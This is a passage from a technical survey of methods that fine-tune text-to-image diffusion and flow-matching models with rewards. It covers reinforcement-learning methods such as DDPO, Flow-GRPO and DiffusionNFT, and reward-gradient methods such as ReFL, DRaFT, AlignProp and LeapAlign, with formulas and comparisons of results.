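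Training without pairs does not seem to reduce quality much on Stable Diffusion 1.5. When Kang and colleagues retrained the methods themselves, Diffusion-KTO beat the original model in 74.2 per cent of comparisons on Pick-a-Pic's test prompts, ahead of Diffusion-DPO at 69.4. But fine-tuning on the liked images alone reached 76.8, so Diffusion-KTO's result probably reflects the quality of those images more than any advantage of its loss. Diffusion-KTO also takes about five times as long to train as Diffusion-DPO, according to Lu and colleagues. There is therefore little reason to split existing pairs into single ratings. If only single ratings are available, fine-tuning on the liked images is a sensible first step, provided they are better than what the model already makes.

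## Training on the model's own images with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning replaces stored pairs with images that the model generates during training. The score given to each image does not have to be differentiable, so it can come from an object detector or a text reader as well as from a learned reward model. The drawback is the compute needed to generate new images for every round of training. Most of the newer methods are designed to extract more training signal from each image.

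### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

DDPO, the method of Black and colleagues, treats the sampler as an agent that makes one decision per denoising step:

| Term | Meaning in image generation |
|---|---|
| State | the prompt $c$, the noise level $t$ and the noisy latent $x_t$ |
| Action | the next, slightly cleaner latent $x_{t-1}$ |
| Policy | the Gaussian from which the sampler draws that latent, with mean $\mu_\theta(x_t,t,c)$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$ |
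| Reward | $r(x_0,c)$ for the finished image, and zero at every earlier step |

This removes the difficulty that forced Diffusion-DPO into approximations, because the likelihood of a single step is easy to compute:

$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c) = -\frac{\|x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \text{constant}$$

A step is likely when the latent that the sampler drew lies close to the mean that the denoiser predicted.

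### The policy gradient and its clipped version

The goal is to raise the average reward $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[r(x_0,c)]$. Changing the weights doesn't alter the reward of an image that already exists, only the chance of generating it. Because the gradient of a probability $p$ equals $p\,\nabla\log p$,

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x_0,c)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_T,\dots,x_0\mid c)\right].$$

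The likelihood of the whole path is the likelihood of the starting noise times the likelihoods of the steps. The starting noise doesn't depend on the weights, so only the steps remain:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x_0,c)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\right]$$

Each step of the sampler adds random noise to the predicted mean. If the final image gets a high reward, the gradient update moves the mean in the direction of that noise, so the model becomes more likely to take similar steps. All the steps of one image get the same reward, including any that made the image worse, so only averaging over many images separates the useful noise from the rest.

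If all rewards were positive, this formula would raise the likelihood of every image, good or bad. Black and colleagues therefore take each image's reward, subtract a running average of the rewards for the same prompt, and divide by the standard deviation of those rewards. The result is the advantage $A$, which is negative when an image's reward is below average.

The formula holds only for images that the current weights produced, so a batch would be good for a single update. To get several updates from it, DDPO multiplies each step's term by the ratio of its new likelihood to its old one,

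$$\rho_t = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)},$$

where $p_{\text{old}}$ is the model that generated the batch. The estimate gets worse as the two models drift apart. DDPO limits the drift with the clipped loss from PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm:

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \min\big(\rho_t A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)\right]$$

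The loss stops rewarding an increase in the likelihood of a good image once $\rho_t$ exceeds $1+\varepsilon$, and a decrease in the likelihood of a bad one once $\rho_t$ falls below $1-\varepsilon$. Black and colleagues needed a very small range, with $\varepsilon = 0.0001$. In each round they generated 256 images and made four updates from them.

The sampler makes images from the guided prediction, which combines the model's predictions with and without the prompt. These two predictions have to work together, but training only the prompted one changes it without adjusting the other. When Black and colleagues tested such training with a simpler method, images deteriorated after the first round. To remedy this, they held the guidance weight constant and used the guided prediction in training as well as in sampling.

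### Reward-weighted regression

There is a simpler way to use rewards, and Black and colleagues took it as their baseline. Reward-weighted regression keeps the pretraining loss, applies it to the model's own images and gives each image a weight that grows with its reward:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[w\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2\right],\qquad w = \frac{e^{\beta r(x_0,c)}}{Z}$$

A cruder version sets the weight to 1 for the best tenth of the images and 0 for the rest, which amounts to repeatedly fine-tuning the model on its best images.

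The method treats the whole image as one decision. Its justification assumes that the denoising loss measures the image's log-likelihood, but the loss only gives a bound on that likelihood. The weights also can't be negative, so a poor image gets a small weight that still pulls the model weakly toward it.

### What DDPO achieved

The first experiments rewarded qualities that are hard to specify in a prompt. Black and colleagues fine-tuned three models from Stable Diffusion 1.4, using animal names as prompts. One model, rewarded for images that compress to small JPEG files, learned to remove backgrounds and smooth what remained. Another, rewarded for images that compress badly, learned to add fine noise. The third, rewarded for high scores from an aesthetic predictor, shifted from photographs to artistic drawings.

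DDPO beat reward-weighted regression on all three rewards for the same number of scored images. Besides the loss, the runs differed in how they collected images, with the regression collecting 10,000 per round. When Black and colleagues refreshed the regression's images more often, its results improved up to a point and then got worse, but they didn't match DDPO's at any setting. DDPO's treatment of denoising as a multi-step process is therefore the likely reason for the difference.

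A further experiment used LLaVA, a vision-language model, to describe each image, and rewarded similarity between the description and the prompt. This anticipated the checklist rewards of later years. The prompts combined 45 animals with three activities: riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes. The original model never produced some of these scenes, such as a dolphin riding a bike, so training on that prompt alone would have had no success to reinforce. The dolphin images improved because skill carried over from the other animals, and the gains extended to animals, objects and an activity outside the training set. Nearly all the images also became more like cartoons, although no prompt called for that style. When prompts specified a number of animals, the model learned to write the number in the picture instead of drawing that many, as in "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles.

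DPOK, which other researchers developed at the same time, adds a KL penalty to a similar policy gradient and mostly trains a separate model for each prompt. Black and colleagues compared DDPO with it on four prompts, using ImageReward as the reward. Without a penalty, DDPO scored higher on every prompt, even though one model had to learn all four. But they took DPOK's numbers from its paper and used their own training settings for DDPO. Their run also shows why someone might want the penalty, because the aesthetic score for "four wolves in the park", which was not used as a reward, began to fall within 25,000 scored images. The comparison is evidence that a model can reach a high reward without a KL penalty, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the images stay good.

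### Adding randomness to a flow-matching sampler

Like SPO, DDPO needs a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step, and the standard sampler of Stable Diffusion 3.5 adds none. With step length $h$, it computes

$$x_{t-h} = x_t - h\,v_\theta(x_t,t,c),$$

so one starting latent always leads to the same image. There is no Gaussian whose likelihood the training could raise, and apart from the starting noise there are no different choices for the reward to compare.

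The Flow-GRPO paper by Liu and colleagues replaces this rule with a random one:

$$x_{t-h} = x_t - h\left[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t+(1-t)\,v_\theta\big)\right] + \sigma_t\sqrt{h}\,\epsilon$$

On the straight path between image and noise, $x_t+(1-t)v_\theta$ is the model's estimate of the pure noise $x_1$. The middle term therefore removes slightly more noise than usual, and the last term replaces it with fresh noise. If the velocity is exact and the steps are small, the two terms balance, so the latents at each noise level have the same distribution as under the ordinary sampler. With 40 steps, images from the two samplers look equally good. Each step is again sampled from a Gaussian, so DDPO's formulas apply.

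The amount of noise is $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, where $a$ is an adjustable constant. With $a = 0.1$, the images in a group vary too little and learning is slow. Raising $a$ to 0.7 speeds up learning, but raising it further to 1.0 doesn't help. With much more noise, the images become so bad that they all score zero and training fails.

### The group-relative advantage

An advantage needs a baseline, the reward one would expect for the prompt. PPO usually trains a second network to predict it. GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, is a method from language models that avoids the extra network by generating a group of $G$ outputs for the same prompt and comparing them with each other:

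$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose four images for one prompt receive rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.224, so the advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. (Software that divides by $G-1$ when computing the standard deviation gives ±1.16 and ±0.39.) The update makes the steps that produced the last two images more likely and those that produced the first two less likely. Reward-weighted regression with $\beta = 1$ would instead give the images weights of 0.18, 0.22, 0.27 and 0.33, so it would still train the model to imitate the image with the lowest reward.

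Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify trivial differences between images. Rewards of 0.47, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.53 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, even though the first four images may be practically equal in quality. If all four rewards are the same, the group provides no signal, so prompts that the model always fails or always gets right are useless for training.

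Flow-GRPO puts these advantages into the clipped objective, averages over images and steps, and subtracts a KL penalty:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1T\sum_{t}\Big(\min\big(\rho_t^iA_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t^i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})\Big)\right]$$

The standard setup uses 48 groups of 24 images, or 1,152 images per round. Liu and colleagues set the penalty weight $\beta$ to 0.04 for object and text prompts and to 0.01 for PickScore. Leaving the penalty out gives about the same reward but reduces image quality or variety.

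### Flow-GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium

Liu and colleagues trained three models from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, each with its own reward. The first used the rule-based GenEval reward, with most of its prompts on placement, counting and matching colours to objects, where the original model was weakest. Its GenEval score rose from 63 to 95 per cent. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 84. In a separate test, they trained on 60 kinds of object and tested on 20 others:

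| Skill | Before | After | Unseen objects, before | Unseen objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Counting | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Colours | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Position | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| A colour for each object | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| Overall | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.90 |

Position improved the most, whereas with preference pairs it barely improved in SDXL and got worse in Stable Diffusion 3. A reward that directly checks placement fixes a fault that general preferences hardly reflect. Counting also extended beyond the training range, though less reliably. After training on two to four objects, the model drew five or six correctly 48 per cent of the time, up from 13 per cent.

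The test uses the same detector and the same kind of prompt as the reward, so a score of 95 per cent overstates how well the model handles prompts in general. T2I-CompBench++ is a better guide because its objects and relationships are quite different. The model also improved on that benchmark, but by much less. Its score for 2D placement rose from 0.285 to 0.545 and its score for counts from 0.593 to 0.675, while texture slipped from 0.734 to 0.724.

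The second model learned to write the requested words on signs. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o to write 20,000 training prompts and 1,000 test prompts. Training raised the model's text accuracy from 59 to 92 per cent. The third model used PickScore as its reward, and its average PickScore on the test prompts rose from 21.72 to 23.31.

The Flow-GRPO paper also compares its method with other ways of using the same scores. All methods generated images in groups of the same size. Supervised fine-tuning trained on the best image in each group, reward-weighted regression trained on all of them, weighted by score, and DPO used the best and worst as a pair. Each method ran once on images from the original model and once on images from a copy of the model in training, refreshed every 40 steps. Flow-GRPO clearly outperformed the others on both PickScore and GenEval. DPO with refreshed images was second,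 and reward-weighted regression did not improve over time.

This is close to a like-for-like comparison, and Liu and colleagues even searched for a good $\beta$ for the DPO run. However, Flow-GRPO always learns from the current model's images, while the other methods used images up to 40 training steps old, so some of its lead may come from fresher data.

### Why ten denoising steps are enough for training

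Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium normally takes 40 steps to generate an image, and generating images uses a large part of the training compute. Liu and colleagues generate the training images in 10 steps and return to 40 after training. In tests without the KL penalty, this made training more than four times faster on all three tasks and left the final reward unchanged.

The 10-step images look visibly worse, with shifted colours and blurred detail. This does little harm because the advantage only compares images within a group, and subtracting the group's mean removes the drop in quality they share. If the prompt asks for four apples, a blurred picture of four still scores higher than a blurred picture of three. What the model learns also carries over to longer schedules, presumably because training changes the velocity the denoiser predicts at a given noise level, while the number of steps is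 a setting of the sampler.

Reducing the number of steps to five gave no consistent further speed-up and sometimes slowed learning, probably because the images became too poor to score reliably.

### DiffusionNFT

*DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains the model without using the likelihoods of denoising steps. It can generate images with any sampler, including deterministic ones, and stores only the finished images and their rewards. It then adds noise to the images, as in pretraining, and trains on a modified flow-matching loss.

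First, it turns each reward $R$ into a number between 0 and 1:

$$r = \frac12+\frac12\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{R-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{Z},\,-1,\,1\right)$$

The mean is over the group, and $Z$ can be a standard deviation. With $Z = 0.224$, rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 become 0, 0.28, 0.72 and 1. One can read $r$ as the probability that an image belongs to a set of good examples.

The method then builds two predictions from the model in training, $v_\theta$, and the copy that generated the images, $v_{\text{old}}$:

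$$v^+ = (1-\beta)\,v_{\text{old}}+\beta\,v_\theta,\qquad v^- = (1+\beta)\,v_{\text{old}}-\beta\,v_\theta$$

With $\beta = 1$, the positive prediction $v^+$ is simply the new model's, and the negative prediction $v^-$ is its mirror image on the other side of the old one. If the new model moves in one direction, $v^-$ moves equally far in the opposite direction. The loss asks $v^+$ to fit the good images and $v^-$ to fit the bad ones, where $v = x_1-x_0$ is the true velocity for the noised image:

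$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[r\,\|v^+-v\|^2+(1-r)\,\|v^--v\|^2\right]$$

The effect is easier to see in the gradient with respect to $v_\theta$:

$$2\beta\left[(2r-1)(v_{\text{old}}-v)+\beta\,(v_\theta-v_{\text{old}})\right]$$

The first term pulls the model toward images with $r$ above one half, pushes it away from those below, and is zero for average ones. The second term pulls the model back toward the old model, with equal strength for every image. This prevents the push away from bad images from growing without limit, which can happen in Diffusion-DPO. A smaller $\beta$ weakens the pull back and allows larger changes. Zheng and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1, or to 0.1 for faster progress.

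Without the negative half, rewards collapsed almost at once, which fits the poor results Hu and colleagues got from fine-tuning models on their own best images. The old copy also has to follow the new model at the right pace. Replacing it after every round made training fast but unstable, while replacing it very slowly wasted time. Zheng and colleagues use a moving average that follows the new model quickly at first and more slowly later.

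DiffusionNFT depends more on the quality of the images it generates during training than Flow-GRPO does, because it also uses the finished images as training targets. The ordinary deterministic sampler gave better results than the random one, especially with PickScore, which is sensitive to leftover noise. For the best-looking results, Zheng and colleagues generated the training images in 40 steps.

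In direct comparisons on four rewards, each used alone, DiffusionNFT trained 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO in elapsed time. On GenEval, it reached a score of 0.98 within about 1,000 iterations, while Flow-GRPO took more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. Both used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the same adapter rank and group size, and both used 10 sampling steps.

Flow-GRPO used guidance and DiffusionNFT did not. Without guidance, the untrained model scores only 0.24 on GenEval, so DiffusionNFT started from a lower score. But each of its sampling steps needed one pass through the denoiser instead of two, which might explain a factor of about two in speed. That is most of the smallest measured gain but little of the largest. The trained model also works without guidance, so generating an image with it takes half as many denoiser passes.

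The same study trained one model on five rewards and compared it with the three models that the Flow-GRPO team had released:

| Model | GenEval | Text accuracy | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with guidance | 0.63 | 0.59 | 22.34 |
| Flow-GRPO, trained on GenEval | 0.95 | 0.66 | 22.51 |
| Flow-GRPO, trained on text | 0.66 | 0.92 | 22.41 |
| Flow-GRPO, trained on PickScore | 0.54 | 0.68 | 23.50 |
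| DiffusionNFT, trained on five rewards | 0.94 | 0.91 | 23.80 |

Training on PickScore alone lowered the GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.54, so the goals conflict when a model is trained on only one of them. The last row shows that one model can do well on all three, but nobody trained Flow-GRPO on the same mixture, so we can't tell whether DiffusionNFT is better at combining them. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) adapts DiffusionNFT to generators that predict an average velocity over a longer stretch of the path.

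### Training only part of the path

Flow-GRPO adds noise and computes gradients at every step. *MixGRPO* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2025) confines both to a window of four consecutive steps and runs the other steps deterministically. The window starts at the noisiest steps, which set the layout, and moves one step toward the clean image every 25 training iterations.

They tested this on FLUX.1-dev, an open flow-matching model with 12 billion parameters. The baseline was DanceGRPO, a close relative of Flow-GRPO that adds noise at all 25 steps but normally trains on 14 of them, chosen at random:

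| Method | Steps trained | Seconds per iteration | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 0.313 | 1.088 |
| DanceGRPO | 14, random | 291 | 0.356 | 1.436 |
| DanceGRPO | 4, random | 150 | 0.334 | 1.335 |
| DanceGRPO | the first 4 | 150 | 0.333 | 1.235 |
| MixGRPO | 4, moving window | 149 | 0.369 | 1.645 |
| MixGRPO-Flash | the first 4 | 83 | 0.357 | 1.624 |

MixGRPO is most fairly compared with the four-step versions of DanceGRPO, which take the same time and do much worse. A likely reason is that their rewards also reflect noise from the 21 steps they don't train on, while in MixGRPO all the noise after the starting latent comes from steps that the update can change. MixGRPO also used an improved random sampler, but this explains little of the difference, since ImageReward was still 1.629 with the standard sampler.

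Moving the window matters less than the method's name suggests. Keeping it on the first four steps gave an ImageReward of 1.580, and placing it at random gave 1.513. A fixed window also lets a faster solver handle all the remaining steps, as in the last row of the table. The faster solver must be used only after the window, because using it before the window as well lowered ImageReward from 1.528 to 1.235 and made the images less detailed and oversaturated.

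The gain held on a score that was not used as a reward in training. With HPSv2.1 as the only reward, MixGRPO raised ImageReward to 1.396 and DanceGRPO raised it to 1.141.

### Finding out which step helped

A single reward for the whole image doesn't show which sampling steps were responsible for it. *TempFlow-GRPO* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of a single step by branching. The sampler runs deterministically to a chosen step, adds different noise there to create several branches, and finishes each branch deterministically, so any difference between the final rewards must come from that step. SPO addressed the same problem with a preference model for unfinished images, whereas branching works with any ordinary reward model.

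Measured this way, the steps differ enormously. Over 200 prompts, PickScore varied most when the noise entered in the first three steps, and hardly at all when it entered near the end. Yet the Flow-GRPO objective gives the late steps more influence. He and colleagues show that it scales the gradient of each step by

$$\sqrt{\frac{h\,(1-t)}{t}}.$$

When all steps have the same length, a step at $t = 0.1$ counts nine times as much as one at $t = 0.9$, even though the image is almost finished at $t = 0.1$. Multiplying each step's loss by its noise level $\sigma_t\sqrt{h}$ removes this imbalance and leaves a factor proportional to $h$. Zheng and colleagues had a similar problem in DiffusionNFT, where training collapsed when they gave the cleaner noise levels more weight.

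Branching measures the effect of the noisiest steps directly, while the stored pairs used in Diffusion-DPO carry little information about them. This could explain the apparent contradiction with Kang and colleagues, who gained nothing from sampling those steps more often in Diffusion-DPO.

The comparison with Flow-GRPO is well matched, because He and colleagues used four starting latents with six branches each, which makes the usual group of 24, and kept the average loss weight at 1. TempFlow-GRPO learned faster on PickScore per training step and per GPU hour, even against a version of Flow-GRPO that they had improved, and reached a higher GenEval score. The GPU-hour comparison is more useful because branching at many steps requires extra sampling.

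### Reusing good images

GRPO discards each batch after training on it, including the rare successes on hard prompts. *OP-GRPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) saves the best image of a group and its denoising path in a buffer. In later rounds, some groups consist of 23 new images and one saved image. The buffer holds only one entry per prompt, and the reward of a saved image shrinks with age so that newer images replace older ones.

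An older model made the saved image, which causes two problems. The first concerns clipping. Simply putting the older model's likelihoods into the ratio $\rho_t$ makes the clipping measure the distance from a model many rounds back, and it then cut off more than 40 per cent of the saved samples. Zhang and colleagues leave the ratio alone and multiply the whole objective by a separate correction,

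$$\prod_t \frac{p_{\text{old}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\text{saved}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)},$$

where $p_{\text{saved}}$ is the model that made the image. This reduced the share of clipped samples to 11.8 per cent.

The other problem comes from the last denoising steps. The sampler adds almost no noise there, so the Gaussians are extremely narrow, and a tiny difference between two models changes the likelihood by a huge factor. A few such steps can dominate the product. OP-GRPO therefore keeps only the earlier part of a saved path and generates the rest with the current model. Training became unstable without this truncation and diverged without the correction.

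On Flow-GRPO's three tasks, OP-GRPO matched Flow-GRPO's final result in 34.2 per cent as many training steps on average. After 1,020 steps, its GenEval score was 0.88, compared with 0.68 for Flow-GRPO. Their best scores were nearly equal, at 0.96 and 0.95, so the method mainly saves time. Both methods used the same model, but the comparison on the image tasks measures steps rather than hours. Each step should take about as long as before, since even a group with a saved image needs 23 new ones. The share of saved samples also needs tuning. At 5 per cent the speed-up was small, and at 25 per cent training was faster but could diverge.

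### Comparing the methods with each other

These speed-ups cannot be multiplied together or ranked. Several of the papers use Flow-GRPO as the baseline, but it reaches a GenEval score of 0.95 within 1,600 steps in Zhang and colleagues' runs and after more than 5,000 by Zheng and colleagues' count, so the two groups evidently define a "step" differently.

Li and colleagues compared several methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with three learned rewards. MixGRPO had the highest HPSv2.1 score, at 0.342, ahead of Flow-GRPO at 0.331 and DiffusionNFT at 0.313. DPO with fresh images had the highest ImageReward score, at 1.500, closely followed by DiffusionNFT at 1.494 and MixGRPO at 1.485. They ran each competing method with the best settings from its own paper, so the methods differed in more than their algorithms. Settings can evidently matter as much as the choice of method, since DiffusionNFT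 hardly improved HPSv2.1 in this test, from 0.307 to 0.313, whereas Zheng and colleagues had raised it from 0.279 to 0.331 with their own prompts and mixture of rewards.

DiffusionNFT is a sensible first choice for a new run on a flow-matching model, because it requires the fewest changes to ordinary training code and works with any sampler. Someone with a working GRPO setup can get much of the available saving in compute by restricting the noise and the gradients to the first few sampling steps.

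## Training with gradients from the reward model

Reinforcement learning uses only a reward model's score. PickScore, HPSv2 and the other learned scores are neural networks, so a program can also compute how the score would change if any pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Reward-gradient methods backpropagate this gradient to update the denoiser's weights. They need far fewer images than reinforcement learning, but they use more memory per image and work only with rewards that have a gradient.

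### From the score back to the weights

After the reward model scores a generated image, the training program backpropagates the score through the reward model, the decoder and the denoising steps, and updates the diffusion model's weights to increase the score. TextCraftor trains the text encoder in the same way.

Number the steps from $N$, the noisiest, down to 1. The deterministic flow-matching sampler computes $x_{i-1} = x_i - h_i\,v_\theta(x_i)$, where $h_i$ is the step length. The weights influence every step, so the chain rule gives the derivative of the clean latent $x_0$ as a sum:

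$$\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial\theta} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i\,J_1J_2\cdots J_{i-1}\,\frac{\partial v_\theta(x_i)}{\partial\theta},\qquad J_k = I - h_k\frac{\partial v_\theta(x_k)}{\partial x_k}$$

Each term covers the effect of the weights on one step. The Jacobian matrices $J$ describe how a small change in the latent passes through the remaining steps.

To compute these derivatives, the backward pass needs the denoiser's activations (the intermediate results inside the network) from every step, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps, $N$. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) estimates that Stable Diffusion needs about 20 gigabytes of memory per step for one image, or about a terabyte for 50 steps.

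The products of Jacobians can also make gradients explode or vanish. With 50 steps, the gradient term for the noisiest step includes a product of 49 Jacobians. If each one enlarges the gradient by 5 per cent, together they make it about eleven times as large. If each one shrinks it by 5 per cent, only about 8 per cent of it is left.

The three remedies below date from 2023. Their results on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 are outdated, but newer methods still reuse parts of the remedies.

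### ReFL: scoring a one-step estimate

Xu and colleagues introduced ReFL, or Reward Feedback Learning, in the ImageReward paper. It runs the sampler without storing activations until a random point in the last 10 of 40 steps. From there, the denoiser jumps straight to an estimate of the clean latent, which for a flow-matching model is

$$\hat x_0 = x_t - t\,v_\theta(x_t).$$

The reward model scores the decoded estimate, and the gradient passes back through the single prediction that produced it. Xu and colleagues chose the range of steps by scoring such estimates throughout the denoising process. In the first 15 steps, all the estimates scored badly, and only after about 30 steps could ImageReward reliably distinguish good images from bad.

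ReFL stores the activations of one denoising step instead of 40, but the reward model scores an estimate of the final image that may still be blurred, and the gradient does not reach the steps that set the layout. Xu and colleagues also added the ordinary pretraining loss to slow overfitting. On prompts from real users, human raters preferred the trained model to Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 58.8 per cent of comparisons.

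### DRaFT: the last K steps

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) scores the finished image instead, which avoids the blurred estimate. Its method, DRaFT-$K$, keeps only the terms for the last $K$ steps in the sum and treats the latent before them as a constant, so it ignores how the weights affected all the earlier steps.

They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2 for 10,000 steps with different values of $K$:

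| Training | Average HPSv2 score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.2695 |
| all 50 steps | 0.3033 |
| last 30 | 0.3116 |
| last 10 | 0.3431 |
| last 5 | 0.3500 |
| last step only | 0.3467 |
| last step, with extra noise samples (DRaFT-LV) | 0.3536 |
| ReFL | 0.3427 |

Clark and colleagues found that the complete gradient performed worst. Its size explodes as $K$, the number of sampling steps it is backpropagated through, grows, and clipping it closed only part of the performance gap. DRaFT-LV adds fresh noise to the finished image, removes it in one step, and sums the reward gradients over several repeats. Two repeats roughly doubled the learning speed for about 10 per cent more computation.

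Training only the last sampling step works, even though the image is nearly complete by then, because the model uses the same weights at every step. When Clark and colleagues switched on the trained adapter only near the end of sampling, the images hardly changed unless it was active for at least 10 to 20 of the 50 steps.

### AlignProp: random truncation

AlignProp, by Prabhudesai and colleagues, draws $K$ at random between 0 and 50 for each update. It trains LoRA adapters, which roughly halves memory use. It also recomputes activations during the backward pass instead of storing them all, which further reduces memory use to 15 gigabytes but roughly doubles the work per training step.

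AlignProp's random truncation of the gradient helps prevent collapse. With the full gradient, the model generated the same image for every prompt within two epochs. The truncated gradient is still somewhat biased, because the last denoising steps contribute to nearly every update and the noisiest to about one in 50, and AlignProp doesn't scale up the terms it sometimes leaves out to compensate.

On four A100 GPUs, AlignProp took 48 minutes to reach the same HPSv2 reward that DDPO reached in about 23 hours. People preferred AlignProp's image quality to DDPO's in 82 per cent of 500 comparisons and to ReFL's in 71 per cent.

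The two groups disagree about $K$. In AlignProp's tests, random truncation gave an average reward of 3.30, a fixed $K$ of 10 gave 3.14, and a $K$ of 1 gave 2.91. These appear to be HPSv2 scores multiplied by ten, and if so, Clark and colleagues got much better results from the last step alone. AlignProp's one-step run may have trained too little. Clark and colleagues used the same learning rate for every $K$, which probably put the larger values at a disadvantage.

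### Reaching the early steps on newer models

Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *LeapAlign* that methods training only the late steps do little to change the image's layout. LeapAlign first generates a complete image without tracking gradients. It then picks two latents at random from the generation path, leaps from the noisier one to the cleaner one with a single velocity prediction, and leaps from there to the end. The reward model scores the complete image, while the gradient flows back through the two leaps. Any step can therefore be trained, and the gradient contains one Jacobian instead of dozens.

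LeapAlign trained FLUX.1-dev on prompts like GenEval's, with HPSv2.1 as the reward. This raised the model's GenEval score from 0.65 to 0.74, compared with 0.72 for MixGRPO, the best reinforcement-learning method in the test. Training took 300 updates of 64 images each, about as many images in total as Flow-GRPO generates in 17 rounds.

Scaling the Jacobian term down to 30 per cent worked best, but removing it lowered HPSv2.1 only from 0.409 to 0.406. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, drop it altogether in one of their methods, FlowBP-Sparse. It sends the gradient at the finished image directly to a few steps chosen from the whole path:

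$$\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial\theta} \approx -\sum_{i\in A} h_i\,\frac{\partial v_\theta(x_i)}{\partial\theta}$$

Memory then depends only on the size of the chosen set $A$, and gradients cannot explode along the chain. However, the gradient for an early step does not account for how later steps will transform its output.

Wang and colleagues trained three current models on HPSv2.1 and also measured ImageReward, which was not a training reward:

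| Method | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | FLUX.1-dev | FLUX.2-Klein-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.950 | 1.009 | 1.141 |
| ReFL | 1.380 | 1.392 | 1.625 |
| DRaFT-LV | 1.367 | 1.391 | 1.626 |
| LeapAlign | 1.443 | 1.437 | 1.655 |
| FlowBP-Sparse | 1.430 | 1.474 | 1.665 |

The newer methods are better, but ReFL still achieves 82 to 92 per cent of FlowBP-Sparse's gain. Their advantage on layout is also less certain than the LeapAlign paper suggests. When Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on general prompts, DRaFT-LV scored 68.3 per cent on GenEval and LeapAlign scored 67.4. Early-step training probably helps mainly when the training prompts specify particular layouts.

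The choice of reward matters more for such prompts. LeapAlign improved FLUX.1-dev's position score from 0.20 to 0.30, a much smaller gain than Flow-GRPO achieved on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a reward that checks positions.

### Why it takes fewer images

Reinforcement learning adds random noise, sees whether the score went up, and reinforces the noise that seemed to help. A standard result called Stein's identity connects this to the gradient:

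$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r(x+\sigma\epsilon)\,\epsilon}{\sigma}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla r(x+\sigma\epsilon)\right]$$

The left side can be estimated from reward scores alone, while the right side requires the reward's derivatives. The two agree on average, but their single samples differ enormously. If the reward changes linearly with a latent of 16,384 numbers, the size in Stable Diffusion 1.5, one sample of the left side with a baseline subtracted is typically 128 times as long as the true gradient and points mostly in irrelevant directions. Averaging about 16,000 samples reduces the error to the length of the gradient itself, while one sample of the right side is exact. This example exaggerates the gap, since real training doesn't need the gradient for every number in the latent, but the gap in real training has the same cause.

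The reported speedups vary. Clark and colleagues maximised an aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO, while Prabhudesai and colleagues report a factor of about 25. Both comparisons are with reinforcement learning methods from 2023, and newer ones such as DiffusionNFT are much faster.

### Rewards without gradients

A reward based on counting objects usually stays the same when pixels change slightly, and jumps only when the detector finds more or fewer objects. Its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so backpropagation provides no training signal. The same applies to the edit distance between requested and rendered text.

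A differentiable substitute can sometimes replace a reward that is not differentiable. Clark and colleagues rewrote JPEG compression in a differentiable form and rewarded images that changed little when compressed. They also used an object detector's confidence as the reward for adding strawberries to a bowl of fruit. The bowls held more and more strawberries as training went on, which shows the weakness of this substitute, since confidence that strawberries are present does not specify how many there should be. The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) also describes work on such surrogate rewards.

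Even a differentiable reward model can be too large to train with, because the gradient has to pass through both the reward model and the decoder. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a reward model that scores latents directly, so the gradient doesn't have to pass through the decoder or a reward model that scores images.

### Exploiting the reward model's errors

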